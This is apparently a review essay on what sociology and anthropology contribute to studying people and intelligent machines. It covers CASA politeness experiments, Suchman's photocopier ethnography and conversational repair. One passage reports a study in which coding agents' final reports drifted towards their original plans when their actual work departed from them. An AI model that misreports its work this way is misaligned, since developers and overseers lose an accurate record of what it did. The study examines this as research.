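# What anthropology and sociology add to the study of people and intelligent machines

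## Why study people and intelligent machines as a social system?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. The field grew up with the personal computer in the 1980s, and its researchers concentrated at first on usability, meaning whether people could find the right command, how many mistakes they made, and how long a task took. A typical study put one person in front of one device. Researchers saw the device as a means to the person's goal, and a good design let the person focus on that goal rather than on the device.

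Testing one user at one screen works well for a spreadsheet. It works less well for an intelligent machine, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own outputs or actions in response to people, such as a chatbot, a share-trading program or a driverless car. A trading program serves its owner, but it also affects the people on the other side of its trades, who aren't its users. Pedestrians have to deal with a driverless car without having any controls. There are also many of these machines, and they respond to one another as well as to people, so a market crash or a traffic jam can result from many small reactions that each look fine on their own and whose combined effect wouldn't show up in a test of one user.

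Researchers who study these situations look at a larger unit called a human-machine social system. This is a group, market or network in which many people and many machines influence one another. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, define their field as the study of how interactions among people and artificial agents produce outcomes in behaviour, organisations and society. The field's boundaries are not yet settled. They count recommender systems as artificial agents because people respond to what these systems show them. An earlier review, *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), set recommender systems aside as background infrastructure. The wider definition is more useful for studying anger and fear, since an algorithm that chooses which posts a person sees can provoke both without addressing that person.

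### Could there be a sociology of machines?

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar (1985) asked this question in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*. He examined how people were then talking about artificial intelligence and "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area such as medical diagnosis. He found much rhetoric about progress and a limited idea of what sociologists might contribute. He suggested that one of the more important options was to use AI to re-examine sociology's central axiom, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour.

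According to Campedelli (2025) in *A Criminology of Machines*, two projects followed from this. Sociologists of science took up the first, which was to study the people who build AI, their routines and the stories they tell. The second, which was to study the machines themselves, made little progress. Campedelli attributes this to a practical limit that has since lifted, because for a long time scholars could only theorise about how machines interact, whereas now they can set up a network of AI agents and observe it.

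Meanwhile the American sociologist Alan Wolfe had defended the axiom, first in a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* and then in *The Human Difference* (Wolfe 1993). He relied on the social theorist George Herbert Mead's distinction between brain and mind. A brain processes information, and a machine might one day match it. But a mind, for Mead, exists only between people, and forms as one person takes in how another will respond. The distinction matters in practice because no set of rules covers every situation. In situations the rules don't cover, people draw on the setting and on each other, while the programs Wolfe knew best needed everything spelled out.

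Wolfe took his test case from Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how much people leave unsaid in conversation. A parent remarks that Dana put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. The parent means that Dana, who is four, has at last reached the slot without an adult's help. Wolfe thought a computer might have trouble telling whether "picked up" meant lifted or collected by car. Even if it could, he doubted that it could work out the rest of what the parent meant.

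As a claim about what machines can do, this is now false. A language model of 2026 picks the right sense of "picked up", infers that Dana is a small child and can explain why the parent is pleased. It can also translate the sentence, another task at which Wolfe judged computers remarkably poor. Language models use neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of many connections instead of following written rules. Wolfe discussed neural networks and thought they came somewhat closer to human thinking than rule-based programs did, but were still a long way off.

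Wolfe also held that people make rules, while machines can only follow them. That claim looks weaker too, given an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) that Bülbül (2026) cites in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*. Groups of language-model agents settled on shared names through repeated encounters, with no central authority to impose them. A naming convention is a minimal rule, but the agents arrived at it among themselves.

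The remaining part of Wolfe's argument never depended on how well machines perform. If a mind requires another mind on the other side, no machine can qualify, whatever it does, and Wolfe admitted that his "human essence test" was rigged in that sense. Yolgörmez (2019), in *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change*, objects that this step makes "social" and "human" define each other, so that a machine that behaves socially fails because it is not human. *The Post-Turing Condition* (2026) still defends Wolfe's position, holding that AI does not generate meaning because meaning comes about irreducibly through social relations.

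Someone studying traffic or markets can leave open whether machines understand anything. When a driver brakes for a driverless car, the traffic changes either way.

### Machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed that scientists study intelligent machines from outside, by observing what they do, as they would study an animal or a person. The 23 researchers included computer scientists, economists, psychologists, biologists and an anthropologist. They objected that the people studying intelligent machines were mostly the people who had built them. Engineers check whether a machine does its job, usually against a benchmark, and they rarely have training in behavioural experiments or social theory. An accuracy score gives little idea of what happens once the machine is used among people.

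Researchers need to observe intelligent machines in use because reading their code is not enough. Companies keep much of the code secret, and even researchers who have it may be unable to predict a machine's output, which also depends on its training data and the situations it encounters.

Rahwan and colleagues took their questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour. Suppose a driverless car overtakes aggressively. A researcher can ask what in its sensors and driving software triggers the manoeuvre (Tinbergen's "mechanism") and whether the car got this behaviour from its engineers, its training data or a later update ("development"). Computer scientists had less often asked why the behaviour persists ("function") and which earlier designs it came from ("evolution"). It may persist, for instance, because buyers prefer cars that favour their own passengers.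 The comparison with animals is weaker for evolution, since a single software update can spread a new behaviour to millions of cars at once.

Studying a machine this way does not make it responsible for what it does. Rahwan and colleagues observe that a dog's owner is responsible for its bites, but it is still useful to know when dogs bite. They also warn against expecting machines to behave like animals or people, because they may behave very differently.

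### Three orders of difference

Rahwan and colleagues distinguished single machines, collections of machines, and machines mixed with people. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues took up the mixed case and called for a "new sociology of humans and machines". Their central claim is that nobody can work out how a mixed group will behave from the people alone or from the machines alone. They group the reasons into first-, second- and third-order differences between mixed groups and all-human ones.

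Driving on a narrow street illustrates all of them. Parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, so when two meet, one driver has to pull into a gap. Drivers decide who by flashing their headlights, waving, and roughly remembering whose turn it is to give way.

If some of the cars drove themselves and nobody could tell which, the first-order difference would be that machines act differently from people. The self-driving cars might react faster and more precisely than a person and do the same thing every time, so traffic would change even if no human driver changed their habits. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that machines generally tend to be more predictable and persistent than people, better informed, and harder to influence. That description is a little dated, because the review concerned mostly simple programs. Agents built on language models do influence one another. In the naming experiment,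 a large enough committed minority of agents could shift the whole group's convention.

Suppose next that every self-driving car has a sign on its roof identifying it as one. People act differently towards a machine when they know it is one, which is the first half of the second-order difference. A driver who would have given way to a neighbour may push through, expecting the machine to stop. This invented example fits the general pattern in the review, which is that people cooperate less with machines and exploit them more. They also feel less gratitude, anger and pride when dealing with machines, though they judge a machine's mistakes more harshly. But in the experiments behind the "computers are social actors" claim, people were polite to computers they knew to be computers, so the pattern is not simple indifference.

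The second-order difference also includes machines meeting other machines. Two self-driving cars trained on human driving can get stuck facing each other because neither gives the wave a human driver would. Tsvetkova and colleagues mention traffic jams of roughly this kind as a reason for designers to train machines separately for encounters with people and with other machines. Bülbül goes further and proposes a separate field for studying encounters between machines. A strength of the proposal is that researchers would study only measurable patterns and would not treat an agent's "I trust you" as evidence of trust. But the two cars also hold up the people behind them, and it is hard to see how one would study the jam without including those people.

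The third-order difference concerns how people deal with one another. If the signs are again removed from the roofs, a driver who suspects that the oncoming car may be driving itself has no reason to wave, and if enough drivers stop waving, the custom dies between humans as well. This is again an illustration, but Yasseri and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Shirado and others (2023), in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control and had to coordinate over many rounds. The researchers varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the two drivers could communicate. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, which the researchers would have missed if they had measured only how well each round went. The effect persisted after they switched the assistance off.

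The study shows that automating part of an encounter can damage a habit of give and take. Whether suspicion alone can do so is a separate question. The effect also need not be harmful. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that the presence of trading algorithms in experimental markets made human traders act more rationally and reduced price bubbles.

Researchers need different comparisons to tell the three apart. To study the first-order difference, they place a machine among people without revealing it. To study the second, they vary what participants believe about their partner while keeping the partner's behaviour constant. To study the third, they watch how people deal with other people while machines are present and, preferably, after the machines have gone. Few experiments do all of this. Tsvetkova and colleagues call for studies that compare mixed, all-human and all-machine networks, with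 both hidden and declared machines.

### Who looks at what

Yasseri and colleagues compare six of the disciplines that work on these questions. In the table below, "digital trace data" are the records people leave when they use online services, and a "sociotechnical system" is a technology together with the people and organisations around it.

| Discipline | Looks at | Asks | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
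| Human-computer interaction | Individuals | How do people perceive AI systems and interact with them? | Experiments, usability studies |
| Social psychology | Individuals | Which mental and social processes shape the interaction? | Experiments, surveys |
| Sociology | Groups and society | How do AI systems change norms, roles and relationships? | Surveys, field studies, digital trace data |
| Organisational studies | Organisations | How do people and AI coordinate their work? | Experiments, field studies |
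| Collective intelligence | Groups | When does a group of people and AI become collectively intelligent? | Experiments, digital trace data, simulations |
| Science and technology studies | Sociotechnical systems | How do AI technologies and societies change each other? | Field studies, case studies |

Researchers can use the same method to answer different questions. On the narrow street, an HCI experiment might vary the car's display to see whether drivers understand what the car is about to do. A social psychologist could run nearly the same experiment to find out whether drivers think the car has intentions. A sociologist would want to know whether the custom of taking turns survives, and would probably have to observe the street for months. Scholars in science and technology studies would ask who allowed the cars onto the street, and how the city and the cars have since changed to suit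 each other.

Anthropology is missing from the six. Its characteristic method is ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their own settings, which overlaps with the field studies in the table. Fieldwork by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman helped bring social context into HCI in the 1980s. But Lindgren and Holmström (2020) point out in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* that this line of work mainly influenced efforts to make computers easier to use. They wanted social scientists to go well beyond usability and ask about power, inequality and what counts as an actor.

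The same article called social scientists "slow starters" on AI and expressed concern that people without the relevant training were taking on the social questions instead. Six years later, Yasseri and colleagues still concede that explicitly sociological research on people and machines is relatively limited, and that much of its theory and method comes from neighbouring fields. This affects how far one can rely on the evidence, because much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies that pair one person with one machine. These studies can detect first-order differences and half of the second-order ones, but they cannot detect third-order differences because no other person takes part.

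## Do people treat machines as they treat other people?

A study of one person and one machine can still show whether the person treats the machine as somebody. That question became hard to avoid in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Weizenbaum explained its simple method in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scanned each sentence for keywords and rearranged it by a rule attached to the most important one. "I am very unhappy these days" could come back as "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the rule worked the same way whatever followed "I am". If it found no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

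Weizenbaum had his program ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that speakers supply this assumption themselves, along with the knowledge and insight they then attribute to the listener.

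People's reactions to the chatbot ELIZA startled its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy even after he explained how ELIZA worked. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

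The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. David Berry, in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), shows that the best-known ELIZA conversation exists in several versions and that someone tidied it up for publication. Berry could not establish who the user in that conversation was, or the secretary's name. The secretary's wish for privacy also doesn't show that she took the program for a person. People like to be alone when they write a diary too, and she may have wanted privacy because the man she sent out of the room was her boss.

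### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on whether people treat computers as they treat one another. They took findings about how people behave toward each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. They concluded that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people apply social rules to computers even though they know they are dealing with machines.

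One finding they borrowed about politeness is that people give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks "How did I do?" than to a third person who asks how the interviewer did. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how Nass's team tested this on 30 Stanford students. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told every student that the same eight answers were correct and displayed messages praising its own performance as a tutor. The students then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", ten on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

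Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who rated it on a different one. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the team took as a sign of white lies. Little about the computer suggested a person, since it had no face or voice and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I". *Are people polite to computers?* reports the same pattern in another 30 people who used computers with voices.

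In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, the computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and displayed either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, participants compared colours on the screen, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human vision, and chose how many comparisons to do. Half did this second task on the computer they had just used and half on an identical one.

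After a useful search, people who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who had moved to a second computer completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60. If good search results had simply put people in a helpful mood, those who moved would have helped just as much. After a mediocre search, people who stayed felt worse and made more mistakes than people who moved, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

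### Why would anyone be polite to a computer?

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed people's social responses to computers to habit. They classed politeness and reciprocity as "overlearned" behaviour, which people have practised so much that a few cues set it off before they consider whether the other party has feelings. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Nass also gave an evolutionary reason. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain never acquired an automatic way of treating anything else differently. On either account, even people who know computers well should respond socially. But people can unlearn a habit, while an evolved response should be as strong today as it was in 1994, because brains don't evolve in thirty years.

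Nass and Moon rejected another possible explanation, that people attribute a mind to the machine. If they did, the people who act politely should also be the ones who say that the computer has feelings. *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) reports that in an early version of the reciprocity experiment, participants did more favours for the helpful computer but did not report feeling indebted to it.

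Habit and attribution are less distinct than this suggests. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, accept two kinds of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. The mindful kind is a considered judgement, and the mindless kind happens without the person noticing. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) reports an experiment that measured both, in which giving a chatbot a persona affected only the mindless kind. The result is fragile, because the effect was not significant when the researchers tested each of the two persuasion strategies separately. Mindless anthropomorphism should also produce nearly the same behaviour as mindless habit, so the two are hard to tell apart in an experiment that measures only behaviour.

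The designs of the two Stanford experiments count against another possible explanation, that people are being polite to whoever wrote the program. The programmer was the same for both machines, so a participant with the programmer in mind should have been as kind at one computer as at the other. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) adds that people treated different computer voices as distinct agents, which is also hard to explain if they were thinking of a single programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, took the programmer explanation seriously, along with the idea that users picture a person in another room.

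Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, agree with Nass that people often respond without much thought, but they doubt that all the habits come from dealing with people. A "script" is their term for the remembered steps of a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer at a bar. After years of using voice assistants and chatbots, people may have separate scripts for machines, and may give a smart speaker a command without "please" as automatically as they say "please" to a waiter.

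If Gambino and colleagues are right, people's responses to machines should change with repeated contact and depend on their experience. They cite research in which children's social responses to robots decreased over time, and a study in which people came to trust a smartphone agent over two months. The theory fits both results, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because researchers can explain almost any result with a script unless they say in advance what it contains. Gambino and colleagues recognise that researchers still need to identify the scripts, and recommend open-ended methods for doing so. They also raise the possibility that people will apply machine scripts to one another.

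### Does the effect wear off?

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people from a Dutch university's participant pool, whose average age was 22.7. The facts, test, self-praise and questions followed the original, and Heyselaar left out only the paper questionnaire. The computer received an average score of 5.7 both from the 74 people who answered on it and from the 58 who answered on a different one. With that many participants, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect much smaller than the one Nass's team reported.

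This result counts against the evolutionary account, but it does not show that people have stopped being polite to computers. Heyselaar mentions that people now tend to assume that computers share data, so participants may have thought the first computer had access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The scores are consistent with this, because both groups averaged close to the polite students of the 1990s, at 5.6, and well above the franker ones, at 4.5. Comparing scores across thirty years and two countries is risky, but a follow-up could ask participants whether they thought the machines were connected. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked, since each group had only ten people.

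Support for the reciprocity result is also mixed. Gerritsen and colleagues gave students a survival puzzle on a computer that offered either relevant or useless advice, then let them rank colours as a favour to the computer. Students did not do significantly more favours for the helpful computer. But each student used the same computer for both tasks, so the study lacked the comparison that made the original persuasive. The researchers also removed seven of their 61 participants for doing far more favours than the rest, which is a weakness because favours were what the study measured.

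A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in people aged 18 to 29 but found one in older adults, particularly those aged about 43 to 51. It suggests that young adults are less sensitive to social cues from computers because they are more familiar with them. But people in their forties have generally used computers for longer than people in their twenties, so if familiarity is the reason, it must depend on the computers people grew up with rather than their total experience. The older group might also be more careful with people's feelings in general, and the same test with a human interviewer would show whether they are.

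Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for writing, so a computer that commented on their answers was new to them. Heyselaar explains other results the same way. Researchers found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This explanation is not convincing, because text chatbots would have to have been familiar by 2003, and robots new in 2016 but familiar five years later. Researchers would need to measure novelty separately from the result, because otherwise they can call a technology new whenever they find the effect.

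Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. Heyselaar cites one in which participants talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. Some users of companion chatbots do become attached to them, however. The falling ratings show that participants' enthusiasm wore off, which is not quite the same as ceasing to apply social rules.

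*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for language models because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If the effect depends on novelty, it will fade as chatbots become ordinary, but it may last if it depends on the cues.

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) gives some support to both. It repeated a 2019 experiment in which some people read chatbot messages in a conversational, human-sounding style. After seven years of growing familiarity with chatbots, the style still gave readers a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The loss of novelty is only one possible reason for the decline, since chatbots have also changed a great deal and effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study.

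### Which cues matter?

Lombard and Xu try to rank the cues. They call a cue "primary" if it is enough on its own to produce a social response. Their main examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape. They class language as "secondary" because its effect depends on the wording. Friendly or informal language works better than formal language, and so does language in which the machine refers to itself.

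Voice has a strong effect and evokes social stereotypes. In a 1997 experiment by Nass and colleagues that Gambino and colleagues describe, people rated a machine with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. But ELIZA and the tutor in the politeness experiment used only typed words. If people responded socially to those, language may belong higher in the ranking, at least in conversation.

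Language models often display human-like behaviour in conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted such behaviours in four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. First-person pronouns were so much more common than other signs of personhood that the researchers also plotted the results without them to make the rest visible. Among the remaining behaviours, GPT-4o most often used language that builds a relationship with the user, followed by claims to inner states such as feelings.

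### How people talk to chatbots

Despite all these cues, users are mostly not polite. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the tone of 249,834 conversations from the spring of 2026 on the website of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, typing bare requests without softening them or acknowledging the replies. They were neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6% (using words such as "please" and "thank you"), rude in 0.9% and excessively deferential in 0.4%. The researchers refined their labels on samples of only ten conversations each, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

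These figures alone do not refute CASA. The students in the politeness experiment gave a computer kinder ratings, which is different from typing "please". People can also be terse with colleagues, and nobody has labelled a matching set of messages from the same users to human assistants.

*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), however, cites research in which people became less polite during conversations with AI, and did so faster than in conversations with other people. Gambino and colleagues would expect roughly this pattern if users start with a script for people and switch to one for machines.

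Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, measuring how closely each message matched the one before it in vocabulary, style and emotional tone. Softening words such as hedges and apologies went with a closer match between people, but with a slightly looser match when ChatGPT used them. Politeness from a machine may therefore not affect people the way politeness from a person does. But some of the difference could arise because the human pairs were chatting as equals about set topics, while many ChatGPT users wanted a task done.

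Users who say "please" to a chatbot may have different reasons. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) notes that politeness normally protects the other person's social standing, and a chatbot has none to lose. It mentions two possible motives, habit and "futuristic caution", which presumably means staying on good terms with machines that could become powerful. Nass had habit in mind, but people who are polite out of caution are not acting mindlessly, because they are making a calculation about the future.

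### What people say, believe and do

When researchers ask directly, many people allow that a chatbot might be conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which most participants gave ChatGPT at least some probability of having experiences, though even an answer of 5% would count. People who used ChatGPT more often gave higher probabilities. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity weakened the impression of a mind, but people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT may choose to use it more.

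What a chatbot says also affects how people see it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) discusses an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which a small group of Koreans read samples of chatbot conversation and judged how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. They rated it more likely to be conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and less likely when it displayed knowledge. The last result is surprising because psychologists usually treat competence as part of what makes something seem human. Perhaps readers associate knowing many facts with computers.

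A company can change all of these features by changing how a chatbot talks. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* therefore proposes an experiment that varies the outward signs of a mind independently of the underlying system, for instance by removing first-person pronouns. If people's judgements about the machine's consciousness change with the pronouns, those judgements are better evidence of how people attribute consciousness than of whether the machine has any.

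It is also unclear what people mean by such attributions. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes what users say from what they think. A user may state that ChatGPT is conscious or imply it by writing "it cares", whether in public or in a private diary. The same sentence could express a firm belief, a suspicion or a game of pretend, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey that records only the sentence.

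*One size fits all?* took a task that measures small acts of consideration between people and adapted it for robots. Participants treated the robots less considerately than people treat one another, even after the researchers adjusted the setting and objects to suit a robot. This agrees with the wider finding that people cooperate less with machines than with other people.

In the 1990s, participants did favours for a computer but did not report feeling that they owed it anything. Thirty years later, many people think there is some chance that ChatGPT is conscious, while most conversations with Claude contain no "please" or "thank you". The two recent findings come from different people using different products, so they cannot show whether someone who believes a chatbot is conscious treats it any better. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think of a machine and then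 observe how the same people treat it.

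## What does watching real encounters reveal?

An experimenter testing whether people are polite to computers has to decide in advance what will count as politeness. Ethnographers and conversation analysts decide less in advance. Over weeks or years of fieldwork, an ethnographer can note things that nobody thought to ask about. A conversation analyst records encounters, usually on video, and transcribes the pauses, overlaps and restarts to work out how people organise talk turn by turn. These methods can capture adjustments that people make without noticing and so would be unlikely to mention in a survey. For instance, a lecturer who sees wrinkled brows will often explain the last point again.

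*A Case for Design Anthropology for Creating Human-Centered AI*, an essay by a design researcher, points out another weakness of interviews about intelligent machines. Most people don't know how AI products work, so they can't say how they would like a self-driving car to behave. The researcher's team learned more by finding out why people enjoy driving.

### A photocopier at Xerox

The classic study of this kind is Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which examines people's first attempts to use a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Lucy Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Users had complained that an earlier version of the copier, which came with written instructions, was "too complicated", and this puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. She saw that they were confused, but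 she was equally confused, and concluded that she would need video to find out why.

The help system was Xerox's response to the complaints. As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, the idea was that if users could not understand the machine, designers could build one that understood them. The user first answered on-screen questions about the original document and the copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan, a fixed series of steps, and displayed the instructions for one step at a time. The last instruction on a screen usually called for an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover. The program then checked the copier's state and displayed the first unfinished step.

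Suchman gave first-time users copying jobs that were known to cause trouble in offices, and left them alone with the machine. Some worked in pairs, which helped her because they had to tell each other what they thought was going on. She set out each transcript in four columns. Two recorded what the users said and did, one for what the machine could detect and one for what it could not. The other two recorded what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it.

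One breakdown occurred while users were copying pages from a bound journal. They had to raise a large section of the copier, called the Bound Document Aid, to reach the glass, and then slide a smaller "document cover" across the glass to shield their eyes from the light. Several users mistook the Bound Document Aid for the document cover. The table shows how the error unfolded, using Suchman's four columns.

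| Undetected by the machine | Detected | Displayed next | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users read that they should slide the document cover to the left, and decide that this means the whole Bound Document Aid | Nothing | The same instruction | The cover is still open |
| They push the aid down | The aid is closed | An instruction to raise the aid | Nobody can copy a bound document with the aid closed |
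| They take this for the next step, then realise they have already done it | Nothing | The same instruction | The aid is still closed |
| They decide to do it again | The aid is open | The instruction to slide the document cover | This is the first unfinished step |
| They look again and find the real cover inside the aid | The cover is closed | An instruction to press Start | The copier is ready |

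The users had a clue at the second step, when one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything to the left, "I just banged it down." But the screen had changed, and in conversation, people who move on to the next instruction have normally accepted what you did about the last one. If they wanted you to try again, they would usually rephrase the request. The copier had gone back a step without indicating it.

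Other users stuck in the same loop explained it differently. One decided that the machine was supposed to make the copy by itself, and waited. Another pair selected "Change task description", hoping for a new instruction, but this returned them to the opening questions. People in the loop kept saying "We did that", which would have prompted an explanation from a human helper, but the copier could register only what they did.

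In another case, the trouble stayed hidden for longer. A user with a document of several loose pages put only the first page in the feeder, because older copiers took one page at a time. The machine made four copies of it and displayed a message that the copies had been made. She asked aloud whether it had made four of the first page and read the message as a yes. The message was correct, but it confirmed her mistaken idea that she should feed the pages one at a time, so she inserted page two. The machine then displayed an instruction to remove the original, because its program treated the job as finished.

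### Plans as resources

The designers had assumed, as was common in AI at the time, that people act by carrying out a plan, so a machine that had the plan could interpret each action by its place in it. Suchman proposed "situated action" instead, the idea that what people do depends on the circumstances they meet as they go along. Plans help people decide what to do and explain it afterwards, but do not determine their actions. A shopping list, for example, doesn't specify which aisle to try first or how to choose between two brands of butter.

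Suchman illustrated the difference with two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to keep to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off for an island and steers by wind, waves and stars, and can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the route. She claimed that all action, however carefully planned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, because even a navigator with a chart must respond to conditions at sea.

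In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) argues that even when everything goes according to plan, someone still has to fit the plan to the circumstances, and no plan can fully specify how to do that. She considered this an unsolved problem for computers. People often take the argument to be that plans sometimes fail and that we then improvise, which she calls a misreading.

In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, disagreed, arguing in *Cognitive Science* that a program working with symbols can also take in its surroundings and adjust to them. Later systems suggest that they were right about what programs can do, and that Suchman was right about how the copier should have worked. An AI agent that writes software typically states a plan, tries something, reads the result and changes course, rather than treating its first plan as a complete description of the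 job.

These agents can also be used to test another part of her argument, that people describe what they did as more planned than it was. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compared each agent's stated plan and final report with the log of what the agent had done. In general, the reports were no closer to the plan than to the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report shifted towards the plan. This shift fits Suchman's account, but it was found in text produced by agents and cannot show that people do the same.

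The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. That alone is not a fault, since a developer doesn't want to hear about every file the agent opened. It is harder to say whether the reports were true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims against the logs, then had 99 of its verdicts checked by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those 99 claims, but the human coder accepted only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how often agents report things they did not do.

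### Do people and machines still have unequal access?

Suchman traced the copier's failures to a difference in what the users and the machine could use to interpret each other. The users had the instructions, the machine, their memory of the last attempt and each other, while the copier had only a few sensors. She compared its view of the users to looking through a keyhole. As a result, a misunderstanding that two people would have cleared up in seconds could stop the whole job.

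Much of what the copier lacked is now available. A model with a microphone and a camera could pick up someone's question about whether this is the document cover, recognise the part and point out the right one. Memory would help with another of Suchman's cases, in which two people had already made a loose copy of their bound document and wanted to go on from there. The copier displayed instructions to start with the bound document again because it had no record of what they had done, whereas a chatbot that keeps the conversation would have one.

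So the particular breakdowns of 1985 came from limits that engineers have since reduced. Suchman's 2021 remark that there had been "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction predates ChatGPT and no longer fairly describes written conversation. A weaker form of her argument still holds, because a chatbot usually has only what the user types, says or points a camera at, and a user who has misunderstood the task may not know what to mention. The woman with the loose pages, for example, had no reason to tell anyone about pages two and three.

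*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a stronger claim, that the inequality is structural and a more powerful model will not remove it. It argues that only the person decides whether an answer is relevant or correct, by standards that come from human social practices, and that people bear the consequences of acting on the answer. The point about consequences is good, but it concerns responsibility and would hold even if the machine had perfect information about the situation. The point about standards resembles Wolfe's argument about minds, since no improvement in a machine's behaviour could count against it. Suchman's claim is more useful to researchers because they can check, case by case, what each side had access to.

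### How people repair misunderstandings

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. A speaker may correct a slip, or a listener may ask "Which one?" and leave the speaker to explain. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

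Repair depends on each side giving the other evidence of what it has understood. Weizenbaum recognised that ELIZA kept a conversation going by concealing its lack of understanding. Current chatbots can ask what a user means and accept a correction, but their fluent replies can also hide misunderstandings. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) argues that some breakdowns damage the shared record that people rely on to notice errors. For instance, if a chatbot answers "Got it" and proceeds on a wrong reading, the user will probably take the point as settled, much as the copier's users did when the screen changed.

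Speech adds a problem of timing. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed video of museum visitors talking to a humanoid robot called Pepper in 2022, and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while they played cards or read the newspaper. Although Pepper followed scripted rules and ChatGPT used a language model, people in both settings shaped their talk around the risk that anything they said, even to somebody else, would set off an unwanted reply.

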